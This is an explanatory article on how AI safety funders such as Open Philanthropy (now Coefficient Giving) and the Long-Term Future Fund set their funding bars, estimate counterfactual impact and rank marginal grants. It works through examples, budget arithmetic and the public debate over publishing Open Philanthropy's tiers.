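# How AI Safety Grantmakers Set Their Funding Bar and Judge Counterfactual Impact

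## What a funding bar is and who sets one

AI safety grantmakers give money, most of it philanthropic, to people and organisations that try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The grants pay for technical research, policy work, and training for newcomers to either field. A small number of foundations and funds supply most of this money. They receive more worthwhile proposals than they can pay for, so each sets a funding bar, which is the lowest expected value for money at which it will still make a grant.

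To see where a funding bar comes from, suppose a funder has $1 million and six proposals. Its staff estimate how much good each proposal would do, in points (an arbitrary unit), then rank the proposals by points per dollar.

| Proposal | Cost | Estimated value (points) | Points per $1,000 | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Long-shot research project | $100,000 | 4,000 | 40 | $100,000 |
| B. Training course | $400,000 | 3,200 | 8 | $500,000 |
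| C. Team testing AI models for dangerous abilities | $500,000 | 3,000 | 6 | $1,000,000 |
| *Budget line* | | | | |
| D. Policy institute | $300,000 | 1,200 | 4 | $1,300,000 |
| E. Conference | $200,000 | 500 | 2.5 | $1,500,000 |
| F. Magazine | $500,000 | 500 | 1 | $2,000,000 |

The funder works down the list and runs out of money after C. Since C yields 6 points per $1,000, the bar is 6. This number is useful because real proposals arrive all year. A grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposal and recommends whether to fund it, can compare each new proposal with the bar instead of with all the others.

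The points are expected values, which the staff calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Project A might have a 10% chance of a finding worth 40,000 points and a 90% chance of producing nothing, which comes to 4,000 points. A still belongs at the top of the list even though the funder will probably get nothing for its $100,000.

If the funder has $1.5 million, it can also fund D and E, and the bar falls to 2.5. Suppose two more applicants then apply. G costs $300,000 and yields 7 points per $1,000, and H costs $200,000 and yields 5. The $1.5 million now pays for A, B, G, C and H. The bar rises to 5, and D and E lose their grants even though their proposals are no worse than before. Whether a proposal falls "below our bar" therefore depends on the competition and the budget as well as on the proposal itself.

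The marginal grant is the one that a funder would make with slightly more money and drop with slightly less. This definition is only approximate on a list of six, because the funder would drop C if the original $1 million shrank but add D if it grew, and D has a noticeably lower ratio. On a list of several hundred, the grants on either side of the line would have nearly equal ratios. Large grants also complicate the choice, because a funder with $900,000 has $400,000 left after A and B and must either fund C only in part or skip to D, which fits but is worse value.

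The falling column of ratios shows diminishing returns. The funder took the best options first, so each further dollar achieves less than the one before. Astral Codex Ten's *The One Comment All The Real Effective Altruists Had About “The Altruists”* (2026) illustrates this with a television drama in which a character claims that a dollar given to charity saves a life. Donors have spent tens of billions of dollars on effective charity, so they would have used up any one-dollar opportunities long ago. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs about $5,000.

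### What an extra donation buys

In the example, the first $1 million bought 10,200 points, an average of 10.2 per $1,000. Another $500,000 would fund D and E, which add 1,700 points, a third of the 5,100 a donor would expect from that average. The average is higher than the points per $1,000 of two of the three grants it covers, because A supplies 4,000 of the points for a tenth of the money. For the same reason, halving the $1 million budget loses less than half the value. It removes C, which accounts for 29%.

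Real portfolios can be lopsided in this way. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger described many of its best grants as "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the bar. Staff had to recruit a founder or more or less build the organisation themselves, and by the time there was something to fund, the decision was easy. Grants like these raise a funder's average and fill its list of successes, but the funder would have made them anyway, so a new donor's money goes to grants near the bar.

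Even when one project is the best overall, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. Suppose the training course in the example asks for a second $400,000. It has already admitted its strongest applicants, so the extra places would yield only 800 points, or 2 per $1,000. A project's room for more funding is the amount it could spend well beyond what it already has or expects, where the bar determines what counts as spending well. With the bar at 2.5, the course has no room left, but if the bar dropped to 1.5, it would have room for another $400,000.

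*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in…*, a December 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many donors and grantees in this field discuss funding, gives examples of organisations with room for more funding. One is the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It and its political arm had just received $2.7 million from one funder and, according to the post, "could deploy more". Another is METR, which tests what AI models can do. It had enough money for the short term, but its computing costs were growing very fast. These are one writer's assessments, and other donors who read the post may fill a gap before a new donor acts.

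The question also arises for the field as a whole. In August 2026, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* described a bet that a lot of philanthropic money would soon arrive and that the field had too few organisations ready for it. If that is right, funders will have to lower their bars unless they help create new organisations.

The estimated values in the example should measure counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if a funder makes a grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose the training course's organizers have some savings and would run a smaller version without the grant, worth 1,200 points. The grant then adds 2,000 points, not 3,200, and its ratio drops from 8 to 5. With the original $1 million, the funder still makes the grant, but it now ranks below C and becomes the marginal grant. The funder's true bar is therefore 5, although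 its staff believed it was 6. If another funder would have paid for the course, the estimate also has to account for what that funder does with the money it saves.

A funder with several programmes has a list of possible grants for each, and can compare the lists at the line between funded and unfunded grants. If the next unfunded AI safety grant would yield 4 points per $1,000 and the last funded pandemic grant yields 2, moving $1,000 from pandemics to AI safety gains 2 points. Berger described equalising marginal returns in this way as Coefficient Giving's historical approach. In his view, besides being efficient, this approach lets a funder back anything above the bar without needing its own grand strategy, and stay open to what grantees know better. He also wrote that, with most budgets growing, the organisation should focus less on marginal trade-offs and more on ambitious projects of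 its own.

A funding bar needs a unit of value, and some fields have one. Forbes India reported that every dollar of Coefficient Giving's global health grants has to create as much value as giving $2,000 to a person in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving later put the bar for global health and wellbeing at 1,000 to one, in a passage that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday* (2026). The two multiples may not use the same unit. Matthews applied his to the unlikely repeal of the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for a small qualifying fleet. He calculated that a 1% chance of repeal ten years early would justify spending $1.7 million, which implies that the early repeal would be worth about 170 billion of his units.

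AI safety funders have no agreed unit like this. Much of their funding is meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody can measure how much a grant has reduced that chance.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India, the couple have given away more than $4 billion and have about $21 billion left across his personal fortune and their foundation. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. AISTOF (the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund) pools money from several donors to make grants quickly.

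The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) developed around the money of one donor, Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, lets funders split the cost of projects they all like without committing any money in advance. Both use the S-process, in which evaluators and funders state their preferences and software allocates the money. On Manifund, a public website, applicants post proposals that anyone can fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in August 2026 and was succeeded by the Transformative AI Fund, specialised in what *Closing the LTFF* calls "small, early-stage, hard-to-fund projects".

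The amounts below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (1 November 2026), whose compiler separated AI safety funding from other funding as far as possible.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | $12,000 to $160m; finds most grantees itself |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Recommends grants to donors giving $1m or more a year |
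| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | "AI resilience"; takes no applications for safety work |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | $100,000 to $15m; finds most grantees itself |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Rounds of about 100 grants, averaging some $550,000 in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Shared rounds for several funders |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic research, through calls for proposals |
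| AISTOF | about $15m | $40m | Urgent gaps |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Up to $500,000; decisions sometimes within days |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1.2m | $4m | Mostly $10,000 to $150,000 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total, so its bar matters more to the field than the other nine combined. But the figures are one compiler's best guesses from public information, and the 2026 column is especially uncertain. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, on the forum LessWrong, estimated Longview's 2026 figure at about $350 million by doubling the first-half growth in a running total on Longview's website. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

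Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is also a plan, and it covers catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. By autumn, Manifund's compiler could find about $287 million of 2026 grants in the two relevant sections of Coefficient's public database, though the database omitted at least one grant, worth $160 million. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare.

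The compiler also warns that some money appears in two rows. AISTOF gave $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, about 30% of Manifund's total for the year. The Long-Term Future Fund put around $2 million of its remaining balance into the first Lightcone Commons round. This double counting doesn't change the overall picture, but it makes the figures in the smaller rows less reliable.

A zero in the table can also be misleading. The OpenAI Foundation did give money away in 2025. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) mentions a $50 million fund for community nonprofits launched that year, which the compiler rightly does not count as AI safety. The Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November 2026, so its $250 million figure is hard to check. The table also excludes government money. In September 2026, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million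 backing from Canada and Germany* reported a commitment of 300 million Canadian dollars to a single AI safety nonprofit.

Some of the ten rows in the table draw on the same donors. Moskovitz, whose fortune backs Coefficient Giving, also supplied $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round. Tallinn supplied $34 million of that round, and both men fund Lightcone Commons. If one of these funders rejects a project, another may still fund it with the same donor's money, because their evaluators differ and can reach different verdicts.

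The funders' niches also mean that they attract different applicants. Someone who wants $40,000 to spend six months on a research idea competes with other small applicants at the Transformative AI Fund or on Manifund. An institute that wants $10 million has to persuade Coefficient Giving or one of the few other funders that make grants that large. The two applicants may face different bars, because money does not automatically move from a funder whose marginal grant is weak to one whose marginal grant is strong. Large funders sometimes move money deliberately. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small, fast grants, and gave it money to run them.

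Funders who back the same kind of work can hold different bars. In 2023 GiveWell said that Open Philanthropy would reduce its support, partly because Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen. Open Philanthropy was also setting a threshold for its uncommitted global health money that it thought might end up slightly above GiveWell's. In that case, a charity between the two thresholds would have cleared GiveWell's bar but not Open Philanthropy's, even if both funders had made the same estimates of what the charity achieves.

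## Open Philanthropy's bar: ranking grants against a spending plan

Open Philanthropy could compare global health charities using a fixed multiple, but it had nothing similar for longtermist grants, which aim to improve the long-run future, mostly by reducing the risk of global catastrophe. These grants funded AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the growth of the effective altruism community. In November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the donors behind it could no longer give, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how far to raise its bar.

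The pause ended around the turn of the year. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), who then led the longtermist side of Open Philanthropy, described what he and his colleagues had done in the meantime. They ranked the grants they had already made, worked out how much they could afford to spend each year, and set a cutoff in the ranking, an exercise he called "very messy".

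### Ranking the old grants

The ranking covered nearly every longtermist grant that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, plus some made by funders linked to FTX. Those funders no longer existed, so projects like those they had supported would need money from someone else. Each team lead ranked their own team's grants, using rough estimates of impact and the grantmakers' intuitions. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leads but also using his own judgement.

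With a single ranked list, staff could take any total budget and see which old grants would have been funded. They used the old grants as a proxy for future proposals.

Karnofsky said that if Open Philanthropy could make only one of two grants, the one it would make should rank higher. This rule can produce a different order from ranking by value per dollar. Suppose a $5 million grant yields 20 points per $1,000 and a $50,000 grant yields 22. Someone who can make only one will pick the large grant, which yields 100,000 points against 1,100. But a funder with a long list of grants can usually make both, and if it has to save money, it should cut the large grant first because each dollar there achieves slightly less.

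Karnofsky later decided that impact per dollar was the better rule. He suspected that most of the rankers had used it anyway, since their instructions were vague on this point. The vagueness probably had little effect on how grants of similar size ranked against each other, but it could have led to some large grants being ranked higher.

Some grants appeared on the list in pieces, which Karnofsky called tranches. Because of diminishing returns, the first $1 million for a project might rank far above the next $1 million. If a funder raises its bar and only the first million clears it, the funder can halve the grant instead of dropping the grantee altogether.

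### How much to spend each year

Staff then needed a budget. They estimated how much annual spending would exhaust the longtermist money in 20 to 50 years, which is a standard annuity calculation. Suppose a fund has capital *K*, earns a return *r* each year after inflation, and spends the same amount *P* at the end of every year. A payment due in *t* years uses up only *P* / (1 + *r*)^*t* of today's capital, because that smaller sum will have grown to *P* by then. If the fund is to run out after exactly *N* years, these smaller sums must add up to *K*:

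*K* = *P* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*N*] / *r*

Solving for the annual payment gives:

*P* = *K* × *r* / [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*N*]

Karnofsky assumed a 5% return. For a 20-year period, 1.05^−20 is 0.377, so the fund can spend 0.05 / 0.623, or about 8% of its initial capital, each year. For a 50-year period, 1.05^−50 is 0.087, so it can spend 0.05 / 0.913, or about 5.5%. The table applies the formula to a $1 billion endowment and adds two shorter periods.

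| Years until the money runs out | Annual spending as a share of initial capital | Annual spending from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | $231m |
| 10 | 13.0% | $130m |
| 20 | 8.0% | $80m |
| 50 | 5.5% | $55m |
| Never | 5.0% or less | $50m or less |

Karnofsky described the difference between the 20-year and 50-year plans, which is $25 million a year in this example, as "not huge". The gap is fairly small because investment returns cover much of the spending in both cases. In the first year the endowment earns $50 million, so the 20-year plan takes $30 million from capital and the 50-year plan takes $5 million.

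The annual budget depended at least as much on longtermist work's share of the money as on the number of years over which it would be spent. Open Philanthropy also funded global health and animal welfare from the same pool, so staff had to guess how much longtermist work would eventually receive. They planned on 30% to 50%, which Karnofsky considered conservative. The share had been about 30% up to the end of 2022. If the $1 billion is the whole pool, the 20-year budget is $24 million a year at 30% and $40 million at 50%. Raising the share from 30% to 50% therefore increases the budget by two-thirds, while shortening the period from 50 years to 20 increases it by a little under half.

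### Drawing the line

Staff divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and added up the cost of funding everything down to tier 2, then tier 3, and so on. Open Philanthropy did not publish these totals. The table below shows the method with invented amounts for a funder with $1 billion, chosen to match the two percentages Karnofsky reported, 40% for tier 4 and 70% for tier 5.

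| Tier | Annual cost of this tier | Annual cost of this tier and all better ones | Share of past spending | How long $1 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8m | $8m | 7% | Indefinitely |
| 2 | $10m | $18m | 16% | Indefinitely |
| 3 | $12m | $30m | 27% | Indefinitely |
| 4 | $14m | $44m | 40% | Indefinitely |
| 5 | $33m | $77m | 70% | About 21 years |
| Below 5 | $33m | $110m | 100% | About 12 years |

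If this funder accepts everything down to tier 5, it immediately spends almost all of its 20-year budget of $80 million. If more good proposals arrive next year, it will have to raise its bar again. If it stops at tier 4, it spends $44 million and can afford to grow.

Open Philanthropy chose a line between these two options, deciding to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 only under certain conditions. A tier-5 grant should not take much staff time to investigate. Investigators also had to consider that Open Philanthropy might stop funding the tier if better opportunities kept appearing, so they were wary of making what amounted to a very long-term commitment to a tier-5 project. Karnofsky said staff broadly agreed on this policy, "with a heavy dose of intuition".

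Under the policy, spending could roughly double before it was on pace to exhaust the capital in about 20 years. The starting rate was therefore about 4% of capital a year, below the assumed 5% return, so at that rate the endowment would keep growing. This made the bar stricter than a 20-year plan required at the time. Karnofsky wanted the slack because he expected good opportunities to grow faster than the available money for the next few years.

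Some readers thought the plan was far too slow for AI. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked in the comments why Open Philanthropy hadn't considered spending its AI money in 5 to 10 years, given that many forecasters had come to expect human-level AI sooner. Robi Rahman argued that it makes no sense to plan 50 years of AI safety research if such systems will arrive in 20. Under the formula, a 10-year plan would let the funder in the example spend $130 million a year, enough for every grant in the table, including those below tier 5.

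Karnofsky replied that even someone who expected transformative AI well within 20 years might want to hold money back. Funders may need it in a "crunch time" shortly before such systems arrive, when they will know much more about what helps. He also thought that even a 10% to 25% chance of AI taking longer was some reason not to spend everything early. He said faster spending could still be right if the grants below the line were good enough, but after looking over the ranking, he thought they weren't.

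The budget nominally determined the bar, but Karnofsky was willing to change the budget if the grants just below the bar seemed valuable enough. In principle, he preferred to set the bar by value alone, but he had not found estimates he trusted enough to act on.

### What cleared the new bar

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking over the 18 months would have reached tier 4 or better, and about 70% tier 5 or better. The new policy covered only some of tier 5, so the share that would still have received funding was between these figures, and Karnofsky suggested 55%. He stressed that this did not make the other 45% bad grants.

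These percentages are shares of dollars, so they are a poor guide to an applicant's chances. Haydn Belfield, another commenter, tried to reconstruct the list from Open Philanthropy's public database and counted 142 grants worth about $235 million. The ten largest made up more than half of the money. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, received one grant of $38.9 million. Moving that grant from one side of the bar to the other would have changed the share that cleared it by about 17 percentage points. The smallest grant was $2,400, and dozens of that size could have changed sides with almost no effect on the percentages. Rubi Hudson asked whether the new bar affected individuals and organisations equally, but the post didn't include the figures needed to answer that.

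Belfield also suggested that a new project would now have to be better than the average longtermist grant of the previous 18 months. That is probably slightly too strict. If 55% of the money clears the bar, the bar is a little below the middle of the list, and a few outstanding grants probably pull the average above it, as project A did in the earlier example.

Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise despite the higher bar, because so many good projects had lost other sources of money. On Belfield's count, Open Philanthropy had been spending about $157 million a year, and 55% of that is $86 million. To keep spending at that level, it would have had to find about $70 million more in grants each year that were at least as good as the ones it kept. Karnofsky encouraged people to keep applying and said strong applicants sometimes underestimated their own proposals.

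### A bar made of examples

The new bar had no number that Karnofsky could give the public. "Tier 4 and above" meant any grant at least as good, per dollar, as the weakest grants in tier 4. He expected investigators to know some of those grants well enough to compare a new proposal with them.

The ranking was ordinal, so it put grants in order without measuring how much better one was than another. This is why Benjamin Todd could not get an answer when he asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as valuable as before. Karnofsky told him that Open Philanthropy had chosen an ordinal approach in large part because longtermist grants are hard to quantify.

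Open Philanthropy used a numerical bar in global health. In its early years, according to Coefficient Giving, it compared its grants with cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, and it generally would not make a grant that did less good per dollar than giving them the money. Average consumption in the United States was about 100 times that of the recipients, and under a common economic model a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who has a hundredth of the money. A programme that raised American incomes therefore had to produce $100 for every $1 spent, which gave a "100x bar". This bar also began with a known example, but it could be a number because staff could measure other grants in the same unit.

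Comparing proposals with known grants can make investigators' decisions more consistent when they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose that, because of this disagreement, one investigator thinks a familiar tier-4 grant reduces the chance of catastrophe by 2 in a million per $1 million spent, and another thinks it is 20 in a million. Both think a new proposal is one and a half times as good. If the bar were a fixed 10 in a million, the first would reject the proposal at 3 in a million and the second would accept it at 30. If they compare it with the tier-4 grant instead, both accept it, because their disagreement about AI risk affects their estimates of both grants in the same proportion.

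It doesn't cancel out when the proposals belong to different fields. Someone who thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as a colleague does will rank AI grants higher relative to pandemic grants. Karnofsky settled such comparisons in the 2023 exercise when he merged the lists, but later proposals would reach investigators one at a time. An investigator who knows only the tier-4 grants in AI policy may apply a different standard from one who knows only those in pandemic preparedness, without either noticing. New staff have the added problem that they weren't there when their colleagues made the reference grants.

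Senior staff can catch some of these differences when they review grants. In the process Open Philanthropy later described, an investigator wrote up the case for a grant and discussed it with senior leaders, who then decided whether to approve it. Leaders who saw proposals from every team were better placed to notice that one team had a lower bar. But Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes an older rule under which senior staff had to be on board with at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more, and up to 10% needed only basic checks for risks to the organisation. This let specialists back ideas their managers didn't understand, but it made decisions somewhat less consistent.

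### The request to publish the tiers

In the most popular comment on Karnofsky's post, a user named weeatquince asked Open Philanthropy to publish the whole list with its tiers, pointing out that funders in global health were already open about their bars. GiveWell still is, and in November 2025 it set its threshold at eight times its benchmark.

Weeatquince was involved with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, but was commenting in a personal capacity. Researchers there found it easier to judge what a new global health charity had to achieve than what a new biosecurity group did. This uncertainty made them and the founders they worked with more hesitant to start projects that would depend on Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams. Weeatquince argued that publishing the rankings would also help other donors find gaps and let outsiders criticise the rankings. As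 evidence, they cited their own critique of the Long-Term Future Fund's neglect of policy work, which had led other funders to look at the area. They could write it only because the fund published its grants and evaluations.

The commenter Aleks_K replied that the list would lead readers to sort organisations into first and second tiers, although staff had ranked particular grants and one organisation might have projects in different tiers. Readers would also see only part of the information behind each ranking, so they could easily misjudge where the bar was. Grantees who saw they were in a low tier would want an explanation, which would take time.

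Another commenter, Jason, doubted the tiers were accurate enough to publish. Staff had compiled them quickly to find a funding line, so they had little reason to separate tier 1 carefully from tier 2. He suggested treating each tier as correct to within one step. A grant in tier 4 might then belong in tier 5, which is the distinction an applicant would want to learn from the list. Jason still thought Open Philanthropy should tell grantees their own tiers privately.

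Others looked for a compromise. Weeatquince suggested removing names and exact amounts. Jonas Vollmer proposed publishing tiers only for grantees who agreed, and offered his own project, the Atlas Fellowship. Peter Wildeford of the research group Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone made the same offer. Belfield estimated that Open Philanthropy would have to contact 100 to 120 grantees, many of whom would want to see their tier, and perhaps dispute it, before agreeing. David Manheim thought that half a dozen examples would provide most of the benefit. Linch Zhang joked that he would opt in if his tier was "pretty good". The weakness of a voluntary list is that the grantees near the bar, whose tiers would be the most informative, have the least reason to volunteer.

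Vollmer withdrew his proposal five days later. He still wanted to know his project's tier, but he no longer trusted readers to interpret the tiers correctly. Karnofsky answered several other questions in March 2023 but did not address the request, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the list.

Using an ordinal bar made this dispute hard to avoid. GiveWell can say "eight times our benchmark" without embarrassing anyone, but Open Philanthropy could explain its longtermist bar only by pointing to real grants that had barely cleared it or just missed. Private feedback would have avoided most of the objections, apart from the staff time, but it would not have helped people who had never received a grant. A few anonymous descriptions of grants on each side of the bar might have helped them more, with much smaller drawbacks than the full list.

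### Later accounts of the bar

Open Philanthropy kept using the tiers after the exercise that produced them. Its *Glossary of terms*, which dates from 2024 or later, describes them as a standing system for ranking grants in the longtermist portfolio, by then renamed Global Catastrophic Risks. Staff assign a tier when they recommend a grant, and tier 5 is the lowest that Open Philanthropy is open to funding. The entry doesn't repeat the special conditions for tier 5, and it refers readers to Karnofsky's post for details.

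By contrast, Open Philanthropy gives a figure for global health in the same glossary: most programmes have to save a year of healthy life for around $50.

Coefficient Giving staff still refer to a bar for AI safety. In 2026 a commenter on the hiring post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* named five organisations that he thought could do some good with another $10 million. A staff member declined to discuss particular groups, but explained that an organisation might be able to use more money well and still not clear "our ROI bar on the current margin" (ROI is return on investment). The staff member did not say what return the bar required.

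Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes faster approval, especially for grants "clearly above our bar". A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, so it matters more whether those two people apply the same bar as their colleagues. The $1 billion planned for 2026 is more than six times the yearly rate for all longtermist grants in 2021 and 2022, based on Belfield's count. Karnofsky's plan had left room for spending to double. The calculation behind the 2023 line must therefore be out of date, but Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a new one or said whether tier 5 is still the limit.

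## The Long-Term Future Fund's bar: scores and a threshold

Unlike Open Philanthropy's longtermist bar, the Long-Term Future Fund's bar was a number. Its managers scored each application, averaged the scores, and made the grant if the average exceeded a threshold, which was 2.9 in August 2023. The scores didn't measure value per dollar, even though a number looks more precise than a tier.

The fund belonged to EA Funds, a group of funds that pool donations and choose which grants to make. In 2020 it held three rounds a year of roughly 50 applications each, so its managers could compare a whole round before spending anything. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, pushed to let anyone apply at any time. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, credited this change with bringing in good projects that other funders had no way to consider. But the managers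 now had to decide on each application without knowing what would arrive next month. A threshold let them do this, and they needed one because the fund went from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 grants, out of 878 applications, in the year to March 2023.

### From scores to decisions

Long-Term Future Fund managers Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh explained the procedure in an August 2023 post for donors, *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* The fund assigned each application to a principal investigator, who weighed the benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their scores. If three managers gave an application 4, 3 and 1, the average would be 2.67. The fund would have made that grant in June 2023, when the threshold was 2.5, but rejected it in August, when the threshold was higher.

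A zero meant that the project would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score meant that it would do harm, but managers differed in when they gave negative scores. One wrote in the comments that if a project seemed slightly harmful but they weren't confident, they usually gave it a low positive score so that keener colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such projects a negative score and offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly. This difference could decide a grant. If two managers give a project 4 and a doubtful third gives it 1, the average is 3.0, which is above the 2.9 threshold. If the third expresses the same doubt as −1, the average falls to 2.33.

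The average score often came from very few people. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one manager estimated that two or three managers rated each application, with more rating large grants and those near the threshold. Another said that the vast majority were evaluated by just one manager each and then quickly checked by the chair, which matches Bergal's account.

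When several managers voted, averaging their scores favoured grants they agreed on. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as 5, 4 and 0, but one manager's high score can't get a grant funded if all the others score it low. After an early round, some managers complained that voting produced grants that everyone vaguely liked but nobody was excited about. In a question session, Long-Term Future Fund (2020), one manager was still unsure whether the fund should seek consensus or support anything that at least one manager was excited about, and suggested reviewing the past grants whose scores had varied most.

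The threshold was 2.0 until FTX collapsed in November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9. According to Zhang, during 2021 and 2022 the fund was to some degree trying to match Open Philanthropy's bar so that longtermist funders would share a standard. After that, the fund raised its bar because of its own finances. By August 2023 it had more and better applications than in the previous three years, and unusually few donations.

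The fund's acceptance rate fell as the threshold rose. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund accepted 50% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported 23.7% for the following 11 months. Both figures exclude desk rejections, applications the managers turned down without a full evaluation. Desk rejections fell from about 25% of all applications to 19%, so a rise in plainly unsuitable applications probably doesn't explain the change. The comparison is rough because each period covers more than one threshold.

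For part of 2023, clearing the threshold didn't guarantee a grant. While the managers were unsure how much money would come in, they put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above the threshold, according to a comment thread on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. An applicant who had emailed the fund twice in four months without a reply wrote in the thread that they didn't know what the hold meant for their application. By September the managers were also holding grants that fell between the old threshold and the new one, while they waited for donations or tried to interest other funders.

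### What each budget would buy

Zhang and Parikh wanted donors to see what the next dollar would pay for. Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score, then added up their costs from the top down. The running total showed how much the fund would spend at any threshold, as in the earlier example with six proposals. He divided the list at five budgets, and he and Zhang picked applications at random from each group. Zhang then altered and blended the details to produce fictional but representative grants.

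| Budget for six months | Threshold | Examples of grants that this budget adds |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year for a theoretical computer science PhD to look for new ways in which advanced AI models fail ($55,000); a four-month fellowship for a senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting what happens inside AI models ($120,000); six months for a consultant to advise a think tank's new existential risk division ($50,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
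| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series about AI and the future ($15,000); two weeks' work on how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety ($2,500) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to try a new research area after an earlier grant without substantial results ($85,000); a project management workshop for longtermist organisations ($10,000) |
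| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue AI alignment research ($40,000); travel to a conference to present a paper that the managers don't find especially valuable ($2,000) |

With $1.2 million, the fund would make all the grants in the first two groups and could spend the remaining $200,000 on the best grants in the third. At the time it had about $1 million, counting its reserves and firm promises, and was trying to raise $5 million. The threshold of 2.9 corresponded to a budget between those two amounts.

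Stipends for AI safety researchers appear at every level of the table, so a donor can't tell from the type of project whether a grant is near the top or the bottom. Grants differ more in how strong the case is for the particular person. Zhang and Parikh advised applicants not to copy the projects in the higher groups, because an applicant's fit with the work mattered so much.

The budget needed for a given threshold also changed over time. Before November 2022 the threshold was 2.0, but the fund had never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months because too few applications cleared that threshold. By 2023 there were enough good applications that funding those that cleared 2.0 would cost $7.5 million over six months.

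The two ends of the table are the least realistic. Zhang and Parikh thought that if the fund had only $100,000 to give away, many of its managers would quit and the rest would put more effort into referring applicants elsewhere. With $10 million, the managers might look for better projects themselves or reconsider saving some of the money, instead of funding weaker projects than the fund ever had before. Zhang and Parikh also ruled out any project they expected to do more harm than good, however much money the fund had.

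### The applications near the line

Zhang described a kind of borderline application in which a student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for 6 to 12 months of support for a research project. Their mentor is excited about the project, but the managers and their advisers aren't. The applicant has shown some interest in the field and above-average competence, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind scored just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so the typical applicant would have narrowly qualified for a grant until the threshold rose in November 2022.

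By November 2023 the managers had a better idea of how much they could spend each month, so they no longer needed to show donors five different budgets. They published ten fictionalised applications that they had narrowly rejected for lack of money, each drawn from one to three real ones. The requests ranged from $7,000 to $130,000 and totalled $467,000. A software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety. A researcher who had written two workshop papers wanted $50,000 to build lie detectors for language models. The fund had supported this researcher before, with results that were fairly good but outside its top 5%. A third applicant needed $10,000, mainly for an immigration lawyer, to qualify for AI policy jobs in the American government.

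A reader asked whether the fund ever offered such applicants less money. Doing the same work for 80% of the price would achieve 25% more per dollar, which might lift a marginal application over the bar. Parikh replied that the fund did this fairly regularly, but that applicants often had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive.

The Long-Term Future Fund later published nine more cases at what it called its decision boundary, with requests ranging from $6,000 to $175,000. The largest would pay for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. The smallest would pay someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable computer programs. Another, for $50,000, would support an organisation in Southeast Asia that recruits and trains people for AI safety work. The fund didn't say which of the nine it had narrowly accepted and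 which it had narrowly rejected, and one reader complained about this.

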